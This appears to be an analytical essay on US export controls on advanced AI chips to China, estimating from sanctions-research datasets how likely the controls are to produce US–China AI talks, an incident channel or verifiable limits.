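The US Commerce Department issued the first rules on 7 October 2022. According to its press release, they would "restrict the PRC's ability to obtain advanced computing chips", maintain supercomputers and make advanced semiconductors. The department said China used these capabilities to build weapons, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses. Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had explained the thinking in a speech. He said the United States used to be content to stay a couple of generations ahead, but in technologies such as advanced chips it now "must maintain as large of a lead as possible".

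Later revisions pursued the same aims. In October 2023 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said that updated rules would "further shut off pathways to evade our restrictions". In December 2024 the Commerce Department said another update was meant to slow China's development of AI that could "change the future of warfare" and to impair its "development of an indigenous semiconductor ecosystem". The second goal extends beyond the armed forces, since a domestic chip industry also supplies chips for phones and cars.

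In these statements, the United States neither asks China to negotiate on AI nor offers to lift the controls in return for a change of policy. When Chinese officials asked Raimondo to ease the controls during her visit to Beijing in August 2023, she refused, telling reporters, "We don't negotiate on matters of national security." Sullivan's aim would also be hard to turn into a demand, because China could hardly meet it without giving up the competition.

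Unlike the chip rules, a less noticed measure issued on 7 October 2022 made a modest demand, with a deadline and an obvious way to comply. The Commerce Department warned that if a foreign government prevented American officials from checking how local companies used American goods, those companies would face extra restrictions after 60 days and could go on its trade blacklist after another 60. China's commerce ministry then allowed more checks, and in December the department removed about two dozen Chinese companies from its list of firms it could not verify. China's response looks like partial acquiescence to a threat.

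### Tightening, relief and what Washington got for it

The chip rules set performance thresholds. In 2022 the Commerce Department restricted chips that were both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia, the leading American maker of AI chips, responded with versions for China that exchanged data more slowly. In 2023 the department dropped the data-speed test and relied mainly on processing performance, which it calculates by multiplying a chip's operations per second by the bit length of the numbers it handles. A data-centre chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a licence. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scores about 2,370. The H200, which President Trump later agreed to let Nvidia sell to China, scores about 15,800.

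| Date | Measure | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | Licences required for advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment | Tighter |
| 17 October 2023 | New thresholds, which also cover the chips Nvidia had redesigned for China | Tighter |
| 2 December 2024 | Limits on high-bandwidth memory and more equipment, with 140 names added to the blacklist | Tighter |
| April 2025 | Licence required for the H20 | Tighter |
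| July 2025 | Officials promise Nvidia licences for the H20 | Looser |
| November 2025 | One-year suspension of a rule extending the blacklist to subsidiaries | Looser |
| December 2025 | Trump announces that approved Chinese customers may buy the H200 | Looser |
| January 2026 | The Commerce Department agrees to consider H200 licences case by case | Looser |
| 16 November 2026 | Licences required for advanced chips going to data centres in five other countries | Tighter |

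In 2025 the Trump administration began trading relief from the controls for other things. In late May it restricted sales of chip design software to China. It dropped the restriction in early July, after China agreed in London to resume approving exports of rare earths, the metals needed for strong magnets. Later that month officials promised Nvidia its H20 licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Reuters, "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets." Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the H20 restriction a "negotiating chip" in the talks. Lutnick also gave a commercial reason, which was to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology.

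The third exchange followed a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping in South Korea on 30 October 2025. Washington suspended for a year its new rule on companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms, and Beijing suspended its newest rare earth controls for the same period. The US government also asked for 15 percent of Nvidia's revenue from H20 sales to China, and later for 25 percent from H200 sales. The announced terms of these deals covered rare earths, tariffs and revenue, but not talks on AI.

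Opening the Chinese market to the H200 seems to have led to few sales. Nvidia told investors in February 2026 that it had earned no revenue from H200 sales to China. In November Bessent spoke of "a paucity of orders from the Chinese on the H200s", according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. He said China was trying to build up its own chip industry and was probably many years behind. He did not say how many H200s Nvidia had shipped, so the total is uncertain, but both statements suggest it is small.

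The rule of 16 November 2026 closes a different route, by which Chinese companies rented computing power from data centres abroad that used chips the companies could not import. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, exporters now need a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the customer has its headquarters in the United States. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

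### The talks on AI

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to have their governments discuss the risks of advanced AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. American officials had said in advance that their technology policies were not up for negotiation, and they used the meeting to raise concerns about China's misuse of AI. Chinese officials objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. No second round followed before Biden left office.

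Biden and Xi met again in Peru on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report, treats that statement as the forerunner of a broader understanding that Bessent announced two years later. At the meeting, Xi also criticised the policy of "small yard, high fences", Sullivan's phrase for guarding a few technologies very closely. The United States tightened the chip controls about two weeks later.

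The next talks came in September 2026, when officials held what China's commerce ministry called their first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, Global Times reported in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led the dialogue, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from Taiwan's UDN.

Xi then visited Washington, and on 25 September the White House announced a standing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the text each government published. The two are nearly identical, except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. Both describe the purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits, and neither commits China to limit anything.

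Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026) pointed out that the White House did not say who would run the incident channel or which incidents it would cover. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other.

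The United States and China had promised another exchange on AI by November 2026. On 10 November, Bessent said he expected it to cover ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). UDN reported that the agreed date was 27 November. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published on 24 November, still described the round as due that month. It is unconfirmed whether the exchange went ahead as planned.

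Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions. That would be a larger commitment than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But no written statement released after the meeting includes the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the Chinese account quoted in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi calls for coordination on safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but does not mention the military. A careful coder would record Bessent's version as one government's claim.

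### What each government said brought the talks about

American officials explained the dialogue by citing dangers that both countries face. Before the September summit, Bessent mentioned out-of-control AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups, Arab48 reported. In November he said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

Beijing's explanation was more diplomatic. In Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesperson called the dialogue a path towards "AI for good and for all" and an integral part of a stable relationship with the United States. Chinese officials discuss the chip controls as a grievance. After the rule of 16 November, the same spokesperson called the controls typical economic coercion that went against what the two sides had agreed, according to the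 Hong Kong outlet etnet's *【ＡＩ】特朗普稱只會向中國賣舊款芯片* (2026).

Neither government, in these statements, credited the controls with getting China to talk. Official explanations are weak evidence about motives, since Beijing would have good reason to hide that it had yielded to pressure. The timing doesn't settle the question either. Biden and Xi agreed to hold the Geneva talks four weeks after the United States tightened the rules in October 2023, which might suggest that pressure worked, but the 2026 dialogue came nine months after Trump loosened them by opening sales of the H200. Several American companies had also disclosed serious incidents with AI agents in the summer of 2026, which gave both governments a new reason to talk, unrelated to chips.

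China also probably gave up nothing by agreeing to talk. Beijing had already sent officials to Geneva in 2024, and it regularly calls for international cooperation on AI, preferably through the United Nations. Washington was not pressing for limits either. According to AFP's report in Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), Trump wrote before the September summit that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and that China took the same position. Under Pape's first test, the dialogue would not count as a success for the controls because no one had demanded it.

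### How each dataset's rules would treat the controls

The HSE and TIES datasets end before 2022, so we have to use their written rules to judge whether the chip controls fit. The answer depends mostly on how each team treats measures that deny a rival something when no demand is attached.

Pape's answer is the simplest. He would leave the controls out as a strategic embargo, since they do not depend on anything China does.

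Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott would probably have classed the controls as attempts to impair military potential. They included CoCom because it had economic as well as military aims, and the chip controls also have both. Advanced chips have many civilian uses, and the department's 2024 goal of impairing China's chip industry is partly economic.

The controls would count as a success only if China's military capability were at least partly impaired and the controls were a substantial reason. China would not have to agree to anything, so the case could be a success even if China refused all talks on AI for ten years. If China signed an AI treaty while its chip industry caught up, the case could be a failure.

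The 31 percent success rate for this class is a poor guide to the chip controls, because force accompanied most of the successes. The exceptions are probably the nuclear disputes with South Korea and Taiwan, in which Washington told each government what to stop. If so, the class contains no success in which the sender denied goods without also using force or making a specific demand.

TIES is the hardest dataset to apply. Its list of issues includes "deny strategic materials", which describes the chip controls very well. But it also requires a demand, and a strict reading of that requirement excludes the controls because officials never told China what would end them.

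A more lenient coder could accept a vague demand. In 2022 the Commerce Department condemned China's military use of advanced computing and its human rights abuses, so the coder might infer a demand to stop both. Only a change in those policies would then count as acquiescence, so an AI dialogue would not be enough. The outcome so far would be coded "unknown" because the case is still open.

Under either reading, coders might also record smaller cases alongside the main one. TIES coders could record the 2022 warning about inspections as a threat that brought partial acquiescence. They could also record the H20 dispute as a settlement after sanctions, if they accept that Washington wanted rare earths in return. A dataset might therefore show that American chip policy won two concessions from China, even though the main controls had won none and neither concession concerned AI.

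The GSDB does not require sanctions to include a demand, so the controls might qualify as punishment for a breach of international norms because of the complaint about human rights. The case would stay open until American officials announced that they had achieved their aim or given it up.

| Scheme | Would the controls be a case? | What would count as success? | Would AI talks alone count? |
|---|---|---|---|
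| Pape | No, a strategic embargo | Nothing, since he does not score embargoes as sanctions | No |
| HSE | Probably, under military potential | Weaker Chinese military capability, with the controls a substantial cause | No |
| TIES, strict reading | No, for lack of a demand | Nothing, unless Washington adds a demand | No |
| TIES, lenient reading | Yes, under "deny strategic materials" | A change in the Chinese policies that officials condemned | No |
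| GSDB | Possibly | An official statement that Washington has achieved a stated aim | Only if talks had been a stated aim |

The UN Targeted Sanctions Consortium's distinction between coercing and constraining explains most of the disagreement. The controls' stated aims are almost entirely to constrain, while people who expect the controls to produce negotiations are predicting coercion.

### Whether denial can turn into leverage

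Measures that begin as denial can later become bargaining leverage. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, described a related plan in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would first keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries to gain a clear lead, then offer to share the benefits of AI with countries that supported its strategy. On this view, the lack of a demand in 2022 means only that the bargaining has not started.

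The deals of 2025 are good evidence that a government can change its mind about whether chip controls are negotiable. Raimondo said in 2023 that national security was not negotiable, but less than two years later Bessent described a chip restriction as a bargaining tool. More deals are possible. Trump said in November 2026 that his government was discussing sales of older chips with China, etnet reported, though Beijing declined to confirm it. HeadTopics reported that he also told Fox News he might allow sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced.

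The AI dialogue and the export controls also come up in the same negotiations. The September round included the first AI dialogue and talks on extending the October 2025 Kuala Lumpur trade truce, which covers the suspended blacklist rule. Officials could easily link the two subjects, though neither side has announced doing so.

The 2025 deals are weaker evidence that the controls would win a concession on AI. China had restricted rare earths, and the United States eased its restrictions partly to restore the supply. A TIES coder could reasonably list China as the sender in that dispute and the United States as the target that conceded. At best, each government eased its restrictions in return for the other doing the same. That left each with roughly what it had before the dispute, whereas a limit on China's AI programmes would require Beijing to accept something new.

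A government also gives up more by lifting sanctions if they were meant to deny the target something. A government that imposed a tariff to win a concession loses little by lifting it once the concession is made, but if Washington lifts the chip controls, it gives up the lead they were meant to protect. Suppose, with invented figures, that Washington values the full controls at 100 and an AI agreement at 60. It would refuse to trade all the controls for the agreement, but it might trade a part it values at 40, such as the limits on older chips.

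China would have to want the offered technology enough to make concessions for it. As a chip ages, Washington gives up less by selling it, but Beijing also has less reason to buy it. The H20 and the H200 may already be examples. Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20 after Washington released it, and Nvidia earned only about $50 million from it in the quarter that ended in October 2025. China may want newer chips or chipmaking equipment much more, but Washington is least willing to sell those.

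Beijing would also need to trust the offer. Within about four months, Washington allowed H20 exports to China, restricted them and promised to allow them again. In November 2026 it tightened the rules in the same week as a friendly summit. A future president could withdraw any relief in a day, so a Chinese official considering a permanent limit on AI in return would have good reason to ask for something more secure.

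If Washington offered to ease the controls in return for Chinese concessions, the coding would change. Hufbauer and colleagues would start a new observation because the sender's aims had changed. TIES coders could open a case on the day an American official told China what it had to do about AI in return. Pape would then count the controls as a sanction, provided that the demand was political and Washington was prepared to lift them if China met it.

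## Estimating the chance that chip controls bring China to AI negotiations

Bringing China to AI negotiations could mean that Chinese officials agree to talk, that the two governments adopt a limited measure such as a channel for reporting AI incidents, or that China accepts limits on advanced AI that Washington can verify. Talks have already taken place, and both governments have agreed in principle to an incident channel. The published terms of their dialogue do not mention verifiable limits.

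### Which past demands the three outcomes resemble

Agreeing to talk would be a small concession, like those sought in the most modest demands in the HSE dataset, since it threatens neither China's government nor its armed forces. But talks would count as a success in any of the datasets only if the United States had asked for them. In 2014 Hufbauer graded the sanctions on Iran a marginal failure even though they had brought Iran to negotiations. Researchers therefore have no success rate for getting a target to talk.

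An incident channel is also a modest demand, and in this case the United States did ask for it. The Business Times' *Bessent hails 'very successful' China talks on AI, trade* reports Bessent saying in September 2026 that Washington had proposed the channel. Because it would bind both governments equally, TIES coders would probably record it as a negotiated settlement, which counts as a success only under their broad definition. It is not yet clear what the channel would cover, so a forecast needs a stricter test, such as whether the two governments have agreed in writing which incidents they must report and are using the channel by the end of 2029.

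The understanding on military AI that Bessent announced in November would be another limited measure. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes him describing it more narrowly, as a rule for any "major military operation". Without a written text or any way to check compliance, it would be hard to tell whether either government was following it.

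Verifiable limits could include a cap, enforced by inspectors, on the computing power used to train a model. The HSE team would probably class a demand for such limits as an attempt to impair military potential. Washington is not making that demand. On 19 November Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as quoted in The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

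### What strict and generous coding measure

The success rate for each class of demand depends heavily on how researchers code the cases. The totals differ because Pape used the 1990 edition of the HSE dataset, while the other two rows are based on the 2007 edition.

| Coding | Modest demands | Ambitious demands |
|---|---|---|
| Strict: Pape finds no more credible explanation than sanctions | 4 of 51 (8%) | 1 of 69 (1%) |
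| Middle: the HSE team thinks sanctions contributed substantially | 22 of 43 (51%) | 48 of 161 (30%) |
| Generous: the sender got at least part of its aim, for any reason | 24 of 43 (56%) | 87 of 161 (54%) |

The strict and middle rates already exclude concessions that the coders thought had other causes. Subtracting the chance of an agreement without controls from either rate would make the same deduction twice. The calculation should start from a rate that counts outcomes regardless of their cause.

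The stricter codings still help us decide how much to subtract. In modest disputes, the HSE team gave sanctions substantial credit for 22 of 24 good outcomes (92 percent), but Pape accepted only 4 of the 17 modest successes he reviewed (24 percent).

The generous success rate for ambitious demands is a poor starting point for verifiable limits, because it includes cases with wars and coups. The 15 HSE disputes over military potential in which no force was used are a closer comparison. Sanctions succeeded in two of them, probably those with South Korea and Taiwan, which both depended on American protection. Excluding those two leaves 13 disputes, and sanctions failed in all of them.

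Thirteen failures do not prove that success is impossible. Laplace's rule, a common correction, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives a 1 in 15 chance of success, or 7 percent. Some of the 13 failures may have involved friendly targets. If only seven involved adversaries, the same rule gives 1 in 9, or 11 percent.

These rates count only the successes that the HSE team credited to sanctions. The team credited sanctions with 55 percent of good outcomes in ambitious disputes generally. If that share applies here, the chance that China comes to AI negotiations for any reason is between 12 percent (7 ÷ 0.55) and 20 percent (11 ÷ 0.55).

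### The estimate in steps

The class rates in the next table come from the HSE data, and the fact that talks have happened comes from the public record. All other figures are illustrative judgments.

| Step | Talks | Working incident channel by the end of 2029 | Verifiable limits by the end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference class | None | Modest demands | Military potential, without force |
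| Class rate, for any reason | None | 56% | 12 to 20% |
| Adjusted for a large, hostile target | None | 37% | 15% |
| Adjusted for what has happened so far | 100% | 60% | 6% |
| Chance without the controls | 90% | 50% | 3% |
| Left for the controls | 10 points | 10 points | 3 points |

The only uncertainty about the AI talks between the US and China is whether they would have happened without the chip controls. China regularly calls for international cooperation on AI. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* describes the 2026 dialogue as part of an eight-point package that also included tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods. The Business Times reported that US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said export controls were not on the agenda when the two sides discussed AI. These are good reasons to think that talks would very likely have happened without the controls.

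**Incident channel.** In HSE, sanctions against hostile countries succeed 18 percent of the time, about half the overall rate, but TIES shows no clear effect of rivalry. No dataset can show the effect of a target as large as China. Cutting the class rate by a third, as a rough allowance for rivalry and size, gives 37 percent. The estimate then rises to 60 percent because China, unlike most targets in this class, has already agreed in principle.

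The deduction assumes that five out of six such agreements would have happened without the controls. Washington proposed the channel without linking it to chips, and incidents with AI agents gave both governments a reason to want one. If the controls' share were Pape's 24 percent, they would account for 14 points instead of 10. The HSE team's 92 percent would raise that to 55, which seems far too high for a dispute in which the sender never tied the controls to its request.

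**Verifiable limits.** The reference class already leaves out South Korea and Taiwan, so lowering the estimate further for China's hostility would count the same disadvantage twice. China's size is a reason to choose 15 percent, slightly below the middle of the range, as the chance that China accepts limits if Washington asks. Trump opposes such limits, though a new president takes office in January 2029. Assuming a 40 percent chance that Washington asks in time, the estimate falls to 6 percent. The controls get credit for half of that, because limits would be a sacrifice for China and relief from the controls is an obvious thing to offer in return.

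The next table changes one input at a time.

| Outcome | Input changed | Range tried | Points left for the controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks | Chance without the controls | 75 to 100% | 25 to 0 |
| Incident channel | Chance with the controls | 40 to 80% | 7 to 13 |
| Incident channel | Share that would have come anyway | Half to all | 30 to 0 |
| Verifiable limits | Chance that China accepts if asked | 5 to 30% | 1 to 6 |
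| Verifiable limits | Chance that Washington asks | 20 to 80% | 2 to 6 |
| Verifiable limits | Share that would have come anyway | None to all | 6 to 0 |

The estimate depends most on how likely a working channel would have been without the controls, which nobody can observe. The controls could even have lowered the chance by making Beijing less willing to cooperate. If it would have been 65 percent without them, they have reduced it by 5 points, to 60 percent.

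The estimate does not adjust for the age of the controls, which have been in force for four years. That age would normally be a reason for pessimism, since Morgan and colleagues find that three-quarters of TIES cases with a known end were over within 2.7 years, and 95 percent within nine. But Washington has not yet demanded anything on AI in return for lifting the controls, so their age is weak evidence of how China would respond to a demand.

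### Why the published success rates cannot be multiplied

A forecaster might prefer to start with a general success rate and adjust it for China's characteristics. In CNAS's *When Do Economic Sanctions Work Best?* (2019), Dursun Peksen puts the success rate at about 40 percent for conventional trade and financial sanctions and about 20 percent for most targeted ones, including those on a single sector. He expects better results when the damage is large and immediate, several countries take part, and the target is a democracy, is an ally or faces a modest demand.

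A forecaster using figures from earlier studies might start at 30 percent for an ambitious demand on China, then multiply by 18/34 because China is hostile, by 27/34 because it is an autocracy, and by 31/37.5 because the United States is acting alone. The result, about 10 percent, is rough because the calculation assumes that these characteristics are unrelated.

An invented set of 200 disputes shows what goes wrong.

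| Target | Modest demands | Major demands | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | 40 of 80 (50%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 44 of 100 (44%) |
| Rival | 10 of 20 (50%) | 16 of 80 (20%) | 26 of 100 (26%) |
| All | 50 of 100 (50%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 70 of 200 (35%) |

In this case, rivals concede less often only because senders make larger demands of them. The true success rate for a major demand on a rival is 20 percent. Multiplying that by 26/35 gives 15 percent, which is too low because it adjusts for the size of the demand twice.

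Multiplying the rates can also overstate the chance of winning a major demand from a rival, if rivals are especially unwilling to give up weapons. A forecaster can avoid both errors only by counting cases that share all the relevant characteristics, and there are very few for a target like China. Regressions can in principle separate overlapping factors, but Felbermayr and colleagues warn that estimates in this field are sensitive to how researchers specify the model.

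Multiplying the chance that Washington asks for limits by the chance that China accepts is valid, because the second figure is the chance that China accepts if Washington asks.

### Threats of tighter controls

Many targets yield before sanctions take effect. That finding would apply if Washington threatened to tighten its chip controls unless China made concessions on AI, but it does not apply to the controls already in force. In TIES, about 25 percent of recorded threats succeeded before any sanction took effect. Those threats involved demands of all sizes, many of them in trade disputes, so the chance of winning verifiable limits on AI with a threat should be well below 25 percent.

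The expected cost to the target was the strongest predictor of whether a threat succeeded. Stopping sales of the H200 would cost China little, because its companies are ordering few. Cutting off parts and servicing for chipmaking machines would probably cost it much more.

Beijing would also have to believe the threat. HeadTopics cites reports that Trump had put off tougher chip limits before the Shenzhen summit, and quotes him as saying he did not want to "insult China" just before arriving. The rule Washington issued that week took effect within days and came with no demands on China, so it was not a threat of this kind. China threatened countermeasures the day after the announcement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. After the 2025 rare earths dispute, American officials have to consider that a threat could lead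 both sides to retaliate and then restore what they had before.

### Offers of relief

Washington could instead offer to ease the controls in return for a concession on AI. The TIES coding manual lists the removal of earlier sanctions as an inducement, alongside aid, trade concessions and political concessions.

The weak link that Bapat and colleagues found between inducements and success probably rests on very few cases. In the version of TIES they used, coders recorded an inducement in only 19 of 888 disputes. For the 2014 version, Morgan and colleagues stopped entering "none" when they found no inducement, because they could have missed one. Governments often make such offers privately, so the data cannot show how much an offer to China would help.

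An offer seems more likely to work if Beijing expects relief from the chip controls to last and if the United States accepts the same limits on AI. Suppose, with invented figures, that the limits would do China 100 units of harm and that lasting relief is worth 150. If Beijing sees only an even chance that the relief will last, it values the offer at 75 and refuses. It would accept only if it thought the chance was better than two in three. But if the United States accepted the same limits, the harm to China might be only 60, because its rival would not gain an advantage. An even chance of lasting relief would then be enough for Beijing to accept.

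The most plausible way for the controls to produce a major agreement is therefore a deal in which both countries accept limits and China gets lasting relief from the controls. Such a deal would require Washington to accept limits on American companies and give up part of the lead the controls are meant to protect.

### The case that an American lead will bring a deal

In *The free world must prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner calls an international safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that any arms control agreement would be unstable because each side would fear that the other was about to race ahead. He hopes instead that a coalition of democracies gains a healthy lead and uses it to "enforce safety norms on the rest of the world". He points to nuclear non-proliferation, in which the United States offered help with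 peaceful nuclear technology and backed the rules with military power.

Because his plan relies partly on military power, it belongs with the disputes over military potential in which senders used force. Sanctions succeeded in 7 of those 14 disputes in the HSE dataset, a much higher rate than in disputes where senders did not use force. But a forecast based on that rate applies to coercion by a dominant military power, and it does not show that chip controls would win a concession. The nuclear precedent is also weaker than it looks, because in Miller's research American sanctions mainly deterred dependent countries that had not yet started a nuclear programme, whereas China already has a large AI industry and does not depend on American protection.

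Anthropic's Dario Amodei is also more concerned with the lead than with bargaining. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he argues that the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek made the controls more important. *A Case for Export Controls in the Wake of Deepseek Kerfuffle* (2025) quotes his prediction that if China cannot get millions of chips, the world will be unipolar, "at least temporarily". Chhabra (2025) similarly told a Senate hearing that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap. These arguments for denying China chips can be right even if China never negotiates.

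Anthropic's *2028* (2026) connects chip controls to negotiations more explicitly. The company thinks tighter controls and action against Chinese firms that copy American models could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It says that productive engagement with China on safety is most likely when the United States is far ahead, and that democracies need a lead to get favourable terms. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies, so it would gain commercially from tighter controls.

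Sanctions research offers some support for this view. High cost to the target is one of the most reliable predictors of success, and Felbermayr and colleagues describe a model in which governments impose sanctions to gain leverage in later negotiations. But Anthropic's claim is comparative, so it could be true even if China would probably refuse. For example, a large lead could raise the chance of verifiable limits from 3 to 6 percent. The lead might also lower that chance if Beijing expected it to be temporary, because China would then do better to wait than to accept limits while behind. The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to limit strategic missiles in 1972, when neither had a commanding lead.

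Bessent has gone further, saying in May 2026 that the two countries could discuss AI "because we are in the lead" and that he doubted the same discussions would be happening if China were far ahead (Avcioglu 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*). That may be true, but removing the controls would not necessarily have put China in front, so the relevant comparison is with a smaller American lead. There were also other possible explanations for the talks. AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models* reported that Anthropic's Mythos model had just exposed major software vulnerabilities, and that Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200.

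### The case that pressure will harden Beijing

Other writers expect an adversarial policy to make cooperation less likely. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* criticises Amodei for ignoring the security dilemma, in which steps one country considers defensive look aggressive to another, and both end up in an arms race. *Panda vs. Eagle*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, accepts much of his analysis but argues that cooperating with China would serve American interests better, partly because advanced AI may not be controllable. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* blames the rivalry on the belief, especially common among American policymakers and think tanks, that the first country to reach human-level AI will win.

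If both governments held that belief, each would think that accepting limits risked permanent defeat, so neither would concede. Aschenbrenner gives much the same reason for rejecting a treaty, though he concludes that the United States should race ahead.

The low success rate against hostile targets is consistent with hardening but cannot prove it, because the datasets count a sanction as a failure whether the target becomes more stubborn or ignores it. They also exclude disputes in which the sender chose cooperation instead, so they cannot show whether cooperation would have worked better.

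Recent evidence is mixed. Two days after threatening countermeasures over the November chip rule, Beijing called for more coordination on AI safety in its account of the Shenzhen summit, so the controls have evidently not prevented modest cooperation. China seems to be turning away from American chips, but the controls cannot be the only cause. Anthropic points out that Beijing's main programmes to develop a chip industry began years before the controls.

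Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, is between the two camps. VOA reported that he told a panel China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, which complicates talks on cooperation. He thinks the September summit's limited results may be close to the most that the current relationship allows. That fits the estimate above that an incident channel is fairly likely but verifiable limits are not.

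### Whether any past case is close enough

A sceptic could object that no earlier dispute is similar enough to be informative. No sender in the datasets has tried to withhold a technology that might transform economies and armies from a rival almost as large as itself. The objection is partly right. The class used for verifiable limits has at most 13 cases, and even if all of them are relevant, finding no successes in 13 cases is consistent with a true rate from 0 to 23 percent.

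A lack of close precedents should widen the range of the estimate without raising it. The features that make AI unusual affect both China's reasons to negotiate and its reasons to refuse. If advanced chips are exceptionally valuable, China loses more by going without them, but it also gives up more by accepting limits on what it can do with them. People who call the case unique also tend to rely on precedents of their own, such as nuclear non-proliferation or earlier arms races, and usually on fewer of them.

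Researchers have made useful forecasts about unusual cases before. Few earlier targets resembled Russia in 2022, a nuclear power and major energy exporter, yet almost all sanctions scholars correctly expected it to keep fighting in Ukraine. Felbermayr and colleagues base that judgment on the broad pattern that sanctions seldom make a government, especially an authoritarian one, stop a military operation it has begun.

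A base rate also shows how much evidence a confident forecast requires. Someone who gives China an 80 percent chance of accepting verifiable limits if asked, instead of 15 percent, raises the odds from about 0.18 to 4. That requires evidence about 23 times as likely to appear if China would accept as if it would not. A Chinese proposal for mutual inspections might be that strong. An agreement to exchange views is much weaker evidence, because China has good reasons to talk whether or not it would accept limits.
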